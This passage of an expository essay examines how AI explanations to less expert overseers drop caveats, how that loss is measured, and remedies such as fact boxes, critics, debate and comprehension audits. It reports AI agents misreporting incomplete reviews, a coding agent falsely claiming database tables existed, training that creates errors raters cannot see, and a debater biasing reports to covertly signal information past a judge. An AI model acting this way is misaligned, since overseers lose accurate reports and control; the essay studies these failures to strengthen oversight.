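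Training can make the remaining errors harder to catch and still reduce the number that reviewers miss. Suppose untrained agents make 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. Reviewers would then catch only 9 of 50 errors, down from 50 of 100, but they would miss 41 instead of 50. Training can increase the number missed if it also creates new errors that raters can't see, as it did with the shopping assistant, or if reviewers who find few errors stop looking carefully.

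The best objection is that human science has the same problem and has still made progress. Scientists also write for reviewers who overlook things, and whole fields have been wrong for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Later experiments could expose AI agents' mistakes in the same way.

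Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing often corrects errors, but reply that in safety research the correction may come too late, because developers who trust a mistaken assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. This reply is convincing for rare, irreversible failures, but weaker for much everyday oversight, where mistakes often show up quickly and with little harm, as they did for the user whose coding agent wrongly said that the database tables existed.

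Developers could also train agents on tasks with known answers and hope that accurate reporting carries over to other tasks. *RLHS* provides some evidence for this. Training on shopping conversations alone, with outcomes shown before the ratings, improved results on three general tests of false claims, flattery and privacy, while ordinary RLHF made the results worse. But researchers could measure that improvement because they already knew how to score the tests. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot directly measure whether the training has carried over to research that nobody can judge reliably.

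## How can the loss be measured?

A developer who wants to reward an AI system for keeping caveats must be able to count the ones it drops. Methods range from formulas that use only the words of an explanation to tests in which someone reads it and makes a decision. Formulas can easily be run on thousands of texts but reveal little about safety. Decision tests reveal much more, but they need suitable readers and many cases.

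### Readability and similarity scores

Researchers who assess plain language summaries often rely on readability formulas, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025). A common one, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The explanation "Install the update. It passed its tests, but nobody tried it on the older machines." has 15 words, 21 syllables and two sentences, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 3.9. Deleting the warning about older machines lowers the grade to 0.9, which counts as an improvement of three school years by this measure.

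Other scores count the words that a rewrite shares with its source. For the X-ray sentence "there could be tiny pleural effusions", the rewrite "there are tiny pleural effusions" takes four of its five words from the source but states a possibility as a fact. "A little fluid may have collected around the lungs" keeps the doubt but shares no words with the source. Scores that compare the meaning of whole sentences have a similar weakness. When Belem and colleagues had models edit scientific findings to sound more or less certain, the typical edit changed two to four words, and a standard measure of similarity in meaning stayed close to its maximum.

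Simplifications can also score better without becoming safer. In *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification*, Hayakawa, Bott and Saggion (2025) trained small models to replace difficult words with easier ones. For one model working in English, the share of replacements that matched a human suggestion rose from 28% to 54%. But when annotators checked other replacements, they found that training had not reduced the harmful ones, such as those that changed the meaning, and had sometimes increased them. Some of the human suggestions also change the meaning. In a sentence about two lenses with the same "focal length", the benchmark accepts "main" and "central" as easier words for "focal".

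Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by scoring accuracy separately from ease of reading. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a 2023 evaluation of simplified medical abstracts in which human raters did this and also split accuracy into completeness and faithfulness. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of why the separation matters. It presents a system that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians or data scientists, starting from a list of how much each factor, such as age, raised or lowered the predicted risk.

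Three AI judges ranked the system's patient explanations as the best of 14 versions for patients. A separate fidelity check found that those explanations preserved the direction of each factor's influence only 70% of the time, compared with 99% for simpler systems that were only told to address a patient. Some departures from the original list were intentional, such as moving factors that patients can change, like body mass index, nearer to the top. But a patient who can't tell whether a factor raised or lowered the risk has lost important information, and a single combined score could have hidden that loss.

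### Comparing certainty

Certainty measures at least target one kind of loss directly. Belem and colleagues write c(x) for the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. The difference in certainty between a source and its rewrite is then

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. "Certainty distortion" is the share of texts in which δ is not zero, and the researchers report increases and decreases separately. The split is necessary because the two can cancel out in an average. If 20 rewrites in 100 sound more certain and 20 sound less certain by the same amount, the average δ is zero, even though 40 rewrites misstate the source's certainty.

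The researchers use a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, to compare the two texts rather than calculating c for each. The model isn't told which text is the original, and it rates on a five-point scale which one sounds more certain. It rates each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because a text's position can affect the rating. If the two ratings favour different texts, the researchers count the pair as unchanged.

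The older classifiers, which score each text separately, missed most increases in certainty when Belem and colleagues tested them on deliberately altered findings. One classifier gave a certainty of 0.997 to a finding that "suggested" that the liver matters in a certain disease. When an edit changed this to "strongly support", the score had little room to rise and reached only 0.999. Another classifier typically registered a large drop for the less certain versions (−1.03 on a scale from −2 to 2) but almost no change for the more certain ones (0.04). A language model that scored each text separately also missed small changes, so the side-by-side comparison matters as well as the choice of model. The older classifiers will therefore probably underestimate certainty inflation.

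To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare the certainty of texts drawn from 240 pairs. The annotators often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 means everyone agrees and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. The researchers also compared each person's answers with the average of the others' answers. The rank correlation was 0.34 for the average annotator and 0.47 for the judge model. Even 0.47 is only a moderate correlation, and because the annotators disagreed so much, no score can predict how a particular overseer will interpret a sentence.

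The validation also included no pairs from the task of rewriting X-ray reports for patients, which produces the texts most like explanations for a lay overseer. The 240 pairs were paraphrases and news-style rewrites.

Even a perfect certainty score would miss many dropped caveats. For example, "It passed its tests" is equally certain with or without the sentence about older machines. The score also depends only on the texts. Peters and colleagues found that laypeople read the same conclusion as broader and more credible than experts do. So an explanation can repeat an expert's sentence word for word, giving a δ of zero, and still leave a lay overseer more confident than the expert intended.

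### Questions that only the source answers

Researchers can test for deleted information by looking for questions that the source answers and the simplified text does not. In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) built such a test from 104 abstracts of medical trials that GPT-4 had simplified. Three annotators trained in linguistics wrote 1,000 questions with answers, with two working independently on each abstract.

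One abstract reported that arm exercise with electrical stimulation of the legs improved the function of an artery, both after single sessions and after repeated ones. The simplified version said only that it could improve "arm function". This led to two questions:

- On what timescales does the stimulation help? The simplified text had deleted the answer.
- How did the researchers measure the benefit? The simplified text had replaced the artery with the whole arm, which is too vague to answer the question.

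Deletions like the missing timescale accounted for 26% of the questions, and vague wording for the other 74%. A check only for missing sentences would therefore overlook most of the losses. About 42% of the lost information came from the abstracts' methods sections and less than 4% from their conclusions. This is worrying for an overseer because the methods often contain the reasons to doubt a conclusion.

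Many lost details don't matter, and the annotators could not list them all. Trienes and colleagues therefore asked them to imagine a patient who might benefit from understanding the trial and to choose what that patient would want to know. The annotators agreed only moderately on which source sentences had lost information (alpha 0.50). GPT-4 found at least part of only 32% of the losses they had identified. A system that broke the source into single facts and checked whether each one followed from the simplified text found 43%. Newer models may do better, but anyone who uses one to search for omissions needs to measure how many it misses.

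Another problem is how the questions are chosen. Trienes and colleagues required each question to make sense to somebody who had read only the simplified text. The rule helps readers who want to learn more, but it restricts the test. If the simplified text never mentioned older machines, an annotator could not ask "Did anyone try the update on the older machines?" and would have to ask which machines the tests covered instead.

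Chan and colleagues gave each summary 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it answered each question its reader had asked the chatbot. A summary could earn full marks by stating that the source did not contain the answer, which is sensible because that statement tells the reader about the gap. But this method can't detect that a summary has omitted a warning if the reader didn't know to ask about it.

For oversight, an expert should write the questions before seeing any explanation and base them on the decision the overseer has to make. For example, "Under what conditions would this advice be wrong?" is more useful than a question about the number of tests. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) takes a similar approach to financial texts, examining which decision-relevant evidence remains in a summary.

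### Planted items and checklists

Researchers can measure the loss by adding a decisive caveat to a source, having a model explain the source, and counting how often the caveat reaches the reader. Because they choose the caveat themselves, they avoid arguments about what was important. They can also word the caveat plainly or technically, or move it from the first page to an appendix, to see which changes cause it to be lost.

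Smyth and colleagues planted defects that tested investigation and reporting together. To test the explanation alone, researchers have to make sure the model has seen the caveat before it starts writing.

A checklist of essential points can also measure the loss. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) uses 60 medical scenarios, each with six to eight critical actions that a good answer should include. One AI model graded each action as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, and then scored the harm from whatever was missing. Another model scored the harm using simpler instructions. Of the 551 responses in which the first model found some harm from omission, the second rated 477 (87%) as harmless.

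Part of that gap comes from using two different models, but Gringras attributes it mainly to the scoring instructions. Two physicians who used the simpler instructions agreed with the second model about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement between an AI judge and people shows that both apply the instructions in the same way, but the instructions may still let omissions through. For a more direct check, researchers can delete the caveat by hand from some explanations and measure how often the judge detects the omission.

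Planted items cover only the kinds of caveat that researchers thought of, and an artificial caveat may stand out more than a real one. Even when a caveat remains in the explanation, the overseer may overlook or misunderstand it.

### Letting a reader decide

In a reader test, a person or a weaker model receives only the explanation and decides what to do. Researchers compare that decision with the right one given full information. If they weight each mistake by the harm it does, they can estimate decision loss directly.

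A good reader test changes only the explanation. In *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a model read a company's financial filing, kept a running summary and then scored a decision. The researchers replaced the summary with one from a run without a certain disclosure and left the filing unchanged. On average, this removed 65% of the disclosure's influence on the decision. Swapping in a summary that mentioned the disclosure when the filing did not recreated 44% of the influence. The experiment covered only 12 companies, but it shows how to test whether a decision depends on the summary or on the source. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) likewise found that many AI monitors approved risky actions more often when a note no longer mentioned that a claimed permission was unverified.

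The measured loss depends heavily on the choice of reader and task. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) counted how often AI assistants left out critical facts when answering everyday questions, such as where to put a petrol generator during a power cut. When the assistant's memory recorded that the user preferred short, simple answers, all five models left out such facts more often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of answers with a critical omission rose from 16% to 64%. But when another model played the user and stated what it would do, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition.

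Cahyono's explanation is that a capable reader fills gaps from its own knowledge. A model can fill in that generators produce deadly fumes, but not that nobody tried this particular update on the older machines. Reader tests for oversight should therefore use caveats specific to the case, so that the reader cannot guess them.

Decision-makers can also choose correctly by luck, since there are often only two options. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The researchers devised tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone.

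### An experiment for oversight

A full experiment would combine planted caveats with a reader test. It extends the comparison of agents' reports for engineers and managers proposed earlier, by adding readers who make decisions. It could work like this:

1. Researchers prepare pairs of test reports on software updates. The two reports in a pair are identical, except that in one the tests left out the older machines and in the other they covered every machine in use. The right decision is to block the first update and approve the second.
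2. The same model explains each report to an engineer and to a manager, once without a length limit and once in 150 words, always with the same instructions about accuracy.
3. Judges who don't know the intended reader record whether each explanation states the caveat, hints at it or leaves it out.
4. Engineers and managers each decide from a single explanation. Some of them read the version written for the other group.

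Suppose the judges found the following. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Explanations that keep the caveat | No length limit | 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| Written for an engineer | 90% (400 words on average) | 80% |
| Written for a manager | 78% (180 words on average) | 75% |
| Difference | 12 points | 5 points |

Without a length limit, the manager's explanations keep the caveat 12 points less often, but they are also less than half as long. When both versions are held to 150 words, the difference is 5 points. Those 5 points are the effect of writing for a different audience, and the other 7 come from differences in length. However, the limit may be stricter for the manager's version, because explaining a technical phrase plainly often takes more words than the phrase itself. Repeating the test at several lengths would show how much this matters.

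The readers' decisions could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose everyone approves the update when the caveat is missing. When it is present, engineers act on it 95% of the time in either version, while managers act on it 40% of the time in the engineer's version and 85% of the time in the manager's version. The engineer's 150-word version includes the caveat 80% of the time, so a manager who reads it wrongly approves 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 = 68% of the faulty updates. The table shows the result for each combination.

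| Faulty updates wrongly approved | Engineer's version | Manager's version |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer decides | 24% | 29% |
| Manager decides | 68% | 36% |

The manager's version loses more caveats, but managers who read it make only about half as many wrong approvals, so researchers who counted only surviving caveats would recommend the wrong explanation for managers. Researchers also need the reports without the caveat, which cover sound updates. A manager who blocked every update would never approve a faulty one, and researchers could detect that mistake only by including sound updates. They could also use these reports to check whether the model adds warnings that the source doesn't support.

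### How many cases it would take

Smaller differences take larger samples to detect. With separate reports for each group, researchers would need about 140 explanations per group for an 80% chance of detecting the invented 12-point difference at the usual significance threshold, and about 1,100 per group for the 5-point difference. Writing both explanations from the same report, as in the design above, would usually reduce these numbers.

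Planting caveats matters most when real ones are rare. If only one real report in 100 contained a decisive caveat, researchers would need about 110,000 reports per group to find 1,100 that did, but only 1,100 per group if they planted the caveats themselves.

Planting doesn't help as much when the loss is rare. If a model keeps the caveat in all of 300 explanations, the true rate of loss could still be about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 explanations without a single loss. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) gives an example of this uncertainty, from summaries that AI agents wrote for their own later use. Among 1,044 summaries by one model, 13 (1.2%) contained a restriction that the source did not support, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.1%. Only one summary contained an unsupported permission, which shows little more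 than that the rate was probably below 0.5%.

Automatic labels make large samples practical, but they add errors. Across several sets of summaries in that study, simple rules flagged 289 cases of unsupported permission, and AI readers confirmed only 39 of them. Nobody read the unflagged summaries, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

Human readers are the most expensive part of the measurement. People who find a caveat in every second explanation may start looking for one, unlike an overseer who encounters a faulty system once a year. To keep the test realistic, each person might judge 20 explanations, only one of which contains the caveat. Collecting 1,000 decisions about the caveat would then take 1,000 people, including both engineers and managers.

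### The nearest existing studies

Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind. Hu measured approvals with and without a warning, but all the overseers were AI models, and the experiment did not compare levels of expertise.

Gringras comes closer to comparing audiences. In 22 pairs of scenarios, a patient and a doctor asked about essentially the same case. A detailed check of eight pairs with five models separated actions that conflict with a model's safety training, such as giving a schedule for reducing a sedative, from those that do not. The models included 69% of the conflicting actions for patients and 82% for doctors, but included the other actions at nearly equal rates (71% and 73%). So the models mostly withheld advice they treated as risky for a patient, which is different from losing a caveat while simplifying. In the sedative case, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give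 the patient a schedule in all five answers, but warned each time that stopping suddenly is dangerous. The questions in each pair also differed in wording, the kind of help requested and at least one clinical detail, so the difference can't be put down to the reader's expertise alone.

Cahyono has the best evidence on the role of answer length. Models left out a critical fact 14 percentage points more often when the assistant's memory described the user as anxious, as preferring short and simple answers, or both. After statistical adjustment for answer length, the difference was only 3 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 6), so most of the increase came with shorter answers. However, the comparison did not use a fixed word limit, and it tests preferences and anxiety more than expertise. When the memory instead recorded that the user worked in the relevant profession, answers were no more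 complete than when it contained nothing about the user's expertise or preferences.

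## What keeps warnings in front of the overseer?

A model can drop a caveat while writing an explanation, or put it where the overseer won't notice it. Some remedies change what the model writes, and others change what the overseer reads, asks or has to know. The best-tested remedy is a table of a drug's benefits and harms, which improved laypeople's choices in randomised trials. Researchers have measured the effect of instructions on a model's wording, but not on an overseer's decision. Most other remedies are proposals or have evidence only from related tasks.

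### Telling the model to be careful

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy, the simplest remedy, can backfire. When a prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion across all models were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request for a summary (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Another prompt, which told models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall. The table shows how often summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% contained one.

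| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the prompt may have backfired in the way that trying not to think of a pink elephant makes people think of one, but they did not test this explanation. The prompt also didn't say which errors to avoid. If a model treats "the drug reduces pain" as an accurate version of "the drug reduced pain in this trial", the prompt would not lead it to keep the narrower wording. That could explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it did harm.

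Belem and colleagues had more success when they named the problem in their instructions. They first told models to keep the meaning, then added an instruction to include nothing unsupported, and then another not to change the certainty of the text. With all three instructions, the share of scientific findings whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites. The first two instructions reduced overstated and understated certainty about equally, and only the third brought the two close to balance. With all three, 19% of paraphrases sounded more certain than their source (down from 27%), and about 21% sounded less certain (down from 24%).

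An overseer who receives one warning that is too weak and another that is too strong can make two bad decisions, even though the errors balance out. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change how certain the claims are, or training models on rewrites that preserve that certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report findings in the past tense. Neither group tested these ideas.

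Specific instructions therefore seem better than general ones, as the results for X-ray reports also suggested. But nobody appears to have tested the instruction an overseer most needs, which is to keep every statement about when the advice would fail.

### Why the advice on temperature conflicts

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of candidates, each with a probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, which researchers call greedy decoding.

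Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for high-stakes summaries. However, Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding (equivalent to temperature 0) increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, compared with their usual temperature of 1. Most of the additional distortions made the text sound more certain.

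Both results can be correct because the researchers measured different things. Suppose a source states, "The drug reduced pain in 40 of 60 patients, which suggests that it may help." The rewrite "The drug helped patients in the trial" drops the doubt but still describes only the people studied, so Belem and colleagues would count it as a distortion and Peters and Chin-Yee would not. The rewrite "The drug may help people in pain" keeps the doubt but extends the claim to everyone in pain, so only Peters and Chin-Yee would count it as a distortion. A low temperature could make the first kind of rewrite more common and the second less common.

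The tasks also differed. A model summarising a whole abstract at temperature 0 might stay close to the abstract's past-tense conclusion, but a model told to reword a single sentence has to change something, and the most likely new wording may have no hedge. This explanation is a guess, since no one has scored the same texts both ways. The models differed too, and only 400 of Peters and Chin-Yee's 4,900 summaries were generated at temperature 0. A low temperature is therefore not a general safeguard, and anyone who changes the setting should check both scope and certainty.

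### Tables with a place for harms

When ordinary prose leaves out a harm, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. In a table with a row for harms, the omission leaves an empty cell, which a reader can notice without expertise.

Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, describe the kind of omission such a table could prevent. American drug companies write their own drug labels, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves. The label for Zometa, which treats high calcium levels caused by cancer, warned that an unapproved dose of 8 mg damages the kidneys, but did not mention that mortality in the main trials rose from 19% to 33% at that dose. The FDA publishes its reviewers' full assessments of new drugs, but these typically run to hundreds of pages.

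Schwartz and Woloshin designed a one-page summary with a table of what happened to people who took the drug and people who did not. Their summary for Abilify, as an additional treatment for depression, shows that patients on the drug improved by 3 points more on a 60-point scale than patients on a placebo, and that an extra 21% developed akathisia, a severe restlessness. An advertisement for Abilify gave no figures for the benefit and listed the restlessness with nausea and headaches.

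The researchers tested the box in two randomised trials published in 2009, which Wiencke describes in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. Some participants saw drug advertisements with facts boxes, and others saw the advertisements with the standard small print. In a 2011 trial with 2,944 people, the researchers added short explanations of two caveats: a drug may lower cholesterol without anyone knowing whether it prevents heart attacks, and less is known about the safety of new drugs.

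| What participants did | With the box or explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that one heartburn drug was much more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Correctly judged how much a drug reduced the risk of heart attack | 72% | 9% |
| Chose a drug shown to reduce heart attacks over one shown only to lower cholesterol | 71% | 59% |
| Chose an older drug over an equally effective new one | 53% | 34% |

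The last two rows are unusually direct evidence that a plainly worded caveat can change a layperson's decision. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that the explanations worked as well when they left the choice to the reader as when they recommended an option. This weakens the case for "well-leading", at least where the caveat is short and the choice is simple.

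These results call for caution, partly because the choices were hypothetical, as Medical Xpress notes in *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011). Almost half of the participants who read about the uncertain safety of new drugs still did not choose the older one. Schwartz and Woloshin were testing their own format and held shares in Informulary, a company they co-founded. The 2009 trials compared the box with advertisements, which rarely give figures for a drug's benefit. The trials therefore show that adding the missing information helps, but not that a table presents it better than a good paragraph would.

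Comparisons with other formats are scarcer. Aubertin, Frese and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension* that the developers of a German guideline found only two small trials and made no clear recommendation. In a later study, people understood a fact box better than a text after six weeks. In their own experiment, Aubertin and colleagues showed 227 people a box about antibiotics for bronchitis, with the figures as natural frequencies (such as "5 out of 100"), percentages or bar charts. Understanding was nearly identical across the three formats. Participants with less schooling gave exact figures slightly less accurately than others when they read percentages, but not when they read frequencies.

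A randomised survey, *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, tested a facts box and a narrative with numbers against the standard leaflet. People understood side effects better with the alternatives, so including the numbers may matter more than putting them in a table.

A facts box can also make a disappointing result hard to miss. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces one for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The box states that the two main trials, taken together, showed no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding. Cochrane reviews use a related format, the summary-of-findings table, which also rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome. The facts box trials did not test such ratings.

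An AI system's report to its overseer could have four required fields:

- what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be
- how certain the main conclusion is, and why
- when the advice would be wrong
- what the system did not read or test.

No published trial appears to have tested such a form with overseers. Its main weakness is that the system can fill in a field badly or falsely. The agents in OverclaimBench were told to state how they had scoped their reviews, yet most of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The data in a drug facts box come from the FDA's reviewers, not the company selling the drug. Similarly, ordinary software could fill in some entries for an AI agent from the transcript, such as the number of files the agent opened. A form also helps less with dangers its designers did not foresee, and a writer can still fill a field with a vague phrase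 such as "some limitations apply".

### Expert editing

An expert who edits a simplified text can restore a caveat or correct a claim that has become too strong. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026) shows how this might work. Im and Färber had GPT-4o-mini simplify summaries of papers on language technology. Readers from other scientific and technical fields found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons and marked the words they still found difficult. Computer scientists then edited 47 of the summaries, with instructions to preserve the strength and scope of the claims.

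One of the model's versions shows why editing might be necessary. In the source, a program for analysing sentences had an F1 score of 86.6%, comparable to another program's. The model wrote that the program "performed quite well with an accuracy of 86.6%". This replaced F1 with accuracy, which is a different measure, and added the judgement "quite well". A reader from another field would probably not notice either change.

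The editors often put technical terms back, such as "computational lexicon" where the model had written "computer-based dictionary". Their versions were about one school grade harder than the model's by the Flesch-Kincaid formula (13.0 against 12.1). Im and Färber did not test the edited summaries on the intended readers or count how many claims the editors corrected. The corpus is therefore a worked example of the method but gives little evidence about whether it protects caveats.

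The bigger obstacle to expert editing is the time it takes. An expert who has to compare every explanation with its source could often advise the overseer directly instead. Editing makes more sense when many overseers will use the same explanation, such as a standard description of a tool's limits. The editor also needs the authority to insist on changes, since writers may not accept them, as the trial of press releases showed.

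### Critics and debate

A second AI model, called a critic, can do some of this checking by pointing out faults in the first model's work, including omissions. The tool that searched medical records found real omissions, but even doctors often disagreed about which of its suggestions mattered. A less expert overseer would have even more trouble judging them.

Debate is meant to reduce that burden. Two models argue opposite sides, a weaker judge decides who wins, and the winner earns a reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written a large piece of software. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the calculation step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first model cites the library's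 documentation, and the opponent replies that the company's computers run a different version. The judge now has to check only the version number.

The author's explanation omitted a condition that a less expert overseer would not think to ask about. The condition came out in the debate because the opponent knew enough to find it and had a reason to mention it. If both debaters lack the relevant record or share a blind spot, the judge will not hear about the problem.

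Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that earlier experiments, mostly with language models as debaters and judges, showed some signs that debate makes judgments more accurate on standard datasets. As in the sandwiching experiment, correct answers are only indirect evidence that a warning would reach the judge. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

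Debate also has a known weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many subclaims that are too hard to check. The honest opponent may know there is a flaw somewhere but be unable to find it. This happened in earlier experiments, though the researchers hadn't planned it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different procedure:

1. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims.
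2. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it says is wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim.
4. If neither model can find a fault in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

The estimator no longer has to find the hidden flaw, because missing evidence counts against the prover. Suppose a prover claims that an update is safe because the tests covered every machine. If the estimator has seen no evidence about the older machines, it can give the subclaim about test coverage a low probability, and the prover then has to produce the evidence.

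The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average with computing effort comparable to the prover's. However, some sound arguments lose, because an honest prover can be sure of winning only if small changes in the probabilities would not overturn its conclusion. Suppose an update is safe only if 50 independent conditions all hold. If each is 99.9% likely, the update is 95% likely to be safe. If each is 98% likely, the figure falls to 36%. An argument this sensitive to small changes will fail even when it is correct. Rejecting such arguments is reasonable for safety but could block useful work. So far the method is a mathematical result, and the proof depends on assumptions about how the problem can be divided.

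### Honest debaters can still be selective

A debate can reach the right verdict and still give the judge a slanted view of the case. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually choose among many honest ways to win, and can do so for its own purposes. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that suggests the cause was neglected maintenance. If the real cause was a design fault, the judge will rightly close this bridge but may leave others of the same design open.

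Holland and colleagues analyse this in a mathematical model in which a debater reports a probability in each of T rounds, and its opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. The debater shifts every report up or down by a small amount, Δ, and the direction of the shift conveys information about a second question. No single report is wrong enough for a challenge to succeed, and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information conveyed about the second question grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a limit, so a long debate can convey a lot even when each shift is harmless on its own.

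The proposed repair lets the opponent also challenge the average error over the last N rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a constant bias does not, so the tolerance for the average can be the single-report tolerance divided by the square root of N. Suppose a single report may be off by up to 1 percentage point, and a debater biases every report by 0.2 points. Each report would pass on its own, but the average over 400 rounds may be off by only 0.05 points, so the bias would be caught. Under the accompanying theorem, an unbiased debater still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while a debater with a sufficiently large constant bias wins less than 1% of the time.

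The repair requires the judge to check more, and Holland and colleagues have not tested it with real models. It also detects only a bias that persists in one direction. If a debater leaves out a single decisive fact, there is no trend to detect, and this may be the kind of omission that matters to the overseer.

### Reading, asking and checking

An overseer can also check the details behind an explanation if it is layered, with a short version first and links from each statement to more detail and finally to the source. The experiment with invented languages gives some support for this approach, because the weaker model did best when it had both the summary and the examples. But a busy overseer may read only the first layer. A decisive caveat in the third layer is almost as easy to miss as the last line of the Columbia slide, so anything that could change the decision belongs in the first.

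Follow-up questions can recover what the first explanation left out, but a less expert overseer may not know what to ask. Standard questions such as "When would this advice be wrong?" and "What did nobody test?" avoid part of this problem because they apply equally to a scanner, a software update or a drug. Asking can work, since coding agents have withdrawn or corrected hundreds of claims after users challenged them, but even an honest system can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

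In a spot check, a checker compares a random sample of explanations with their sources. If a share q of all explanations has lost a caveat, the chance of finding at least one of them among n independent checks is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With a loss rate of 25%, 17 checks are enough for a 99% chance. With a rate of 5%, it takes 90. Spot checks are therefore good at revealing that caveats are often dropped, but they can miss a single dangerous explanation that isn't in the sample. The checker also has to be able to understand the source.

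Referring cases to an expert addresses that last problem but uses scarce expert time. In the invented example of approving AI systems, an expert who always recovers the caveat prevents 1.61 units of harm per system if the explanations omit it. If simple explanations keep the caveat and the overseer notices it 90% of the time, the expert prevents only 0.16 units. Good explanations therefore prevent mistakes and also make referral less often worth an expert's time.

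An overseer's sense of needing help is a poor guide to when to refer a case, because easy texts can make people less inclined to consult an expert. A rule set in advance is safer, such as requiring a referral whenever a mistake would be irreversible or a required field is empty. No study appears to have compared such rules with letting the overseer decide.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people instead of the explanation. They worry about AI companies where models write most of the code and staff approve it without understanding it. In open-source AI projects, human review comments per thousand lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026, by 64% for code with detectable AI use and by 54% for other code. This suggests reviewers are paying less attention to each line, although fewer comments don't prove less understanding.

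In a comprehension audit, independent auditors with technical training choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a system change, and study its code, results and records before telling the people responsible. Those people then get short notice of a meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam. They have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce answers.

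The auditors expect the team to understand the design, the software and the process thoroughly, and to be reasonably familiar with the findings. They do not expect anyone to explain a model's internal workings beyond what the field understands. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to answer questions. A team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues want the audits to carry no penalties for individuals, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know.

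An audit could reveal a lost caveat because the auditors prepare their questions from the original material. If a team learned about an update only from an AI system's favorable summary, which didn't mention that some machines were untested, a question about those machines would reveal the omission. People might also read more carefully if they expect an audit.

But auditors can examine only a sample. As with spot checks, 17 random audits would very probably reveal a problem affecting a quarter of the work but could easily miss one affecting a twentieth. Auditors who rely on AI tools to prepare may miss the same caveat as the team. They may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. Because the team passes collectively, the manager who makes the final decision may still not know what one engineer knows. The method, which nobody has piloted yet, also sets a standard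 that a lay overseer could not meet. It can show that a decision needs somebody more expert, but it does not make an explanation easier to understand.

### One caveat and several safeguards

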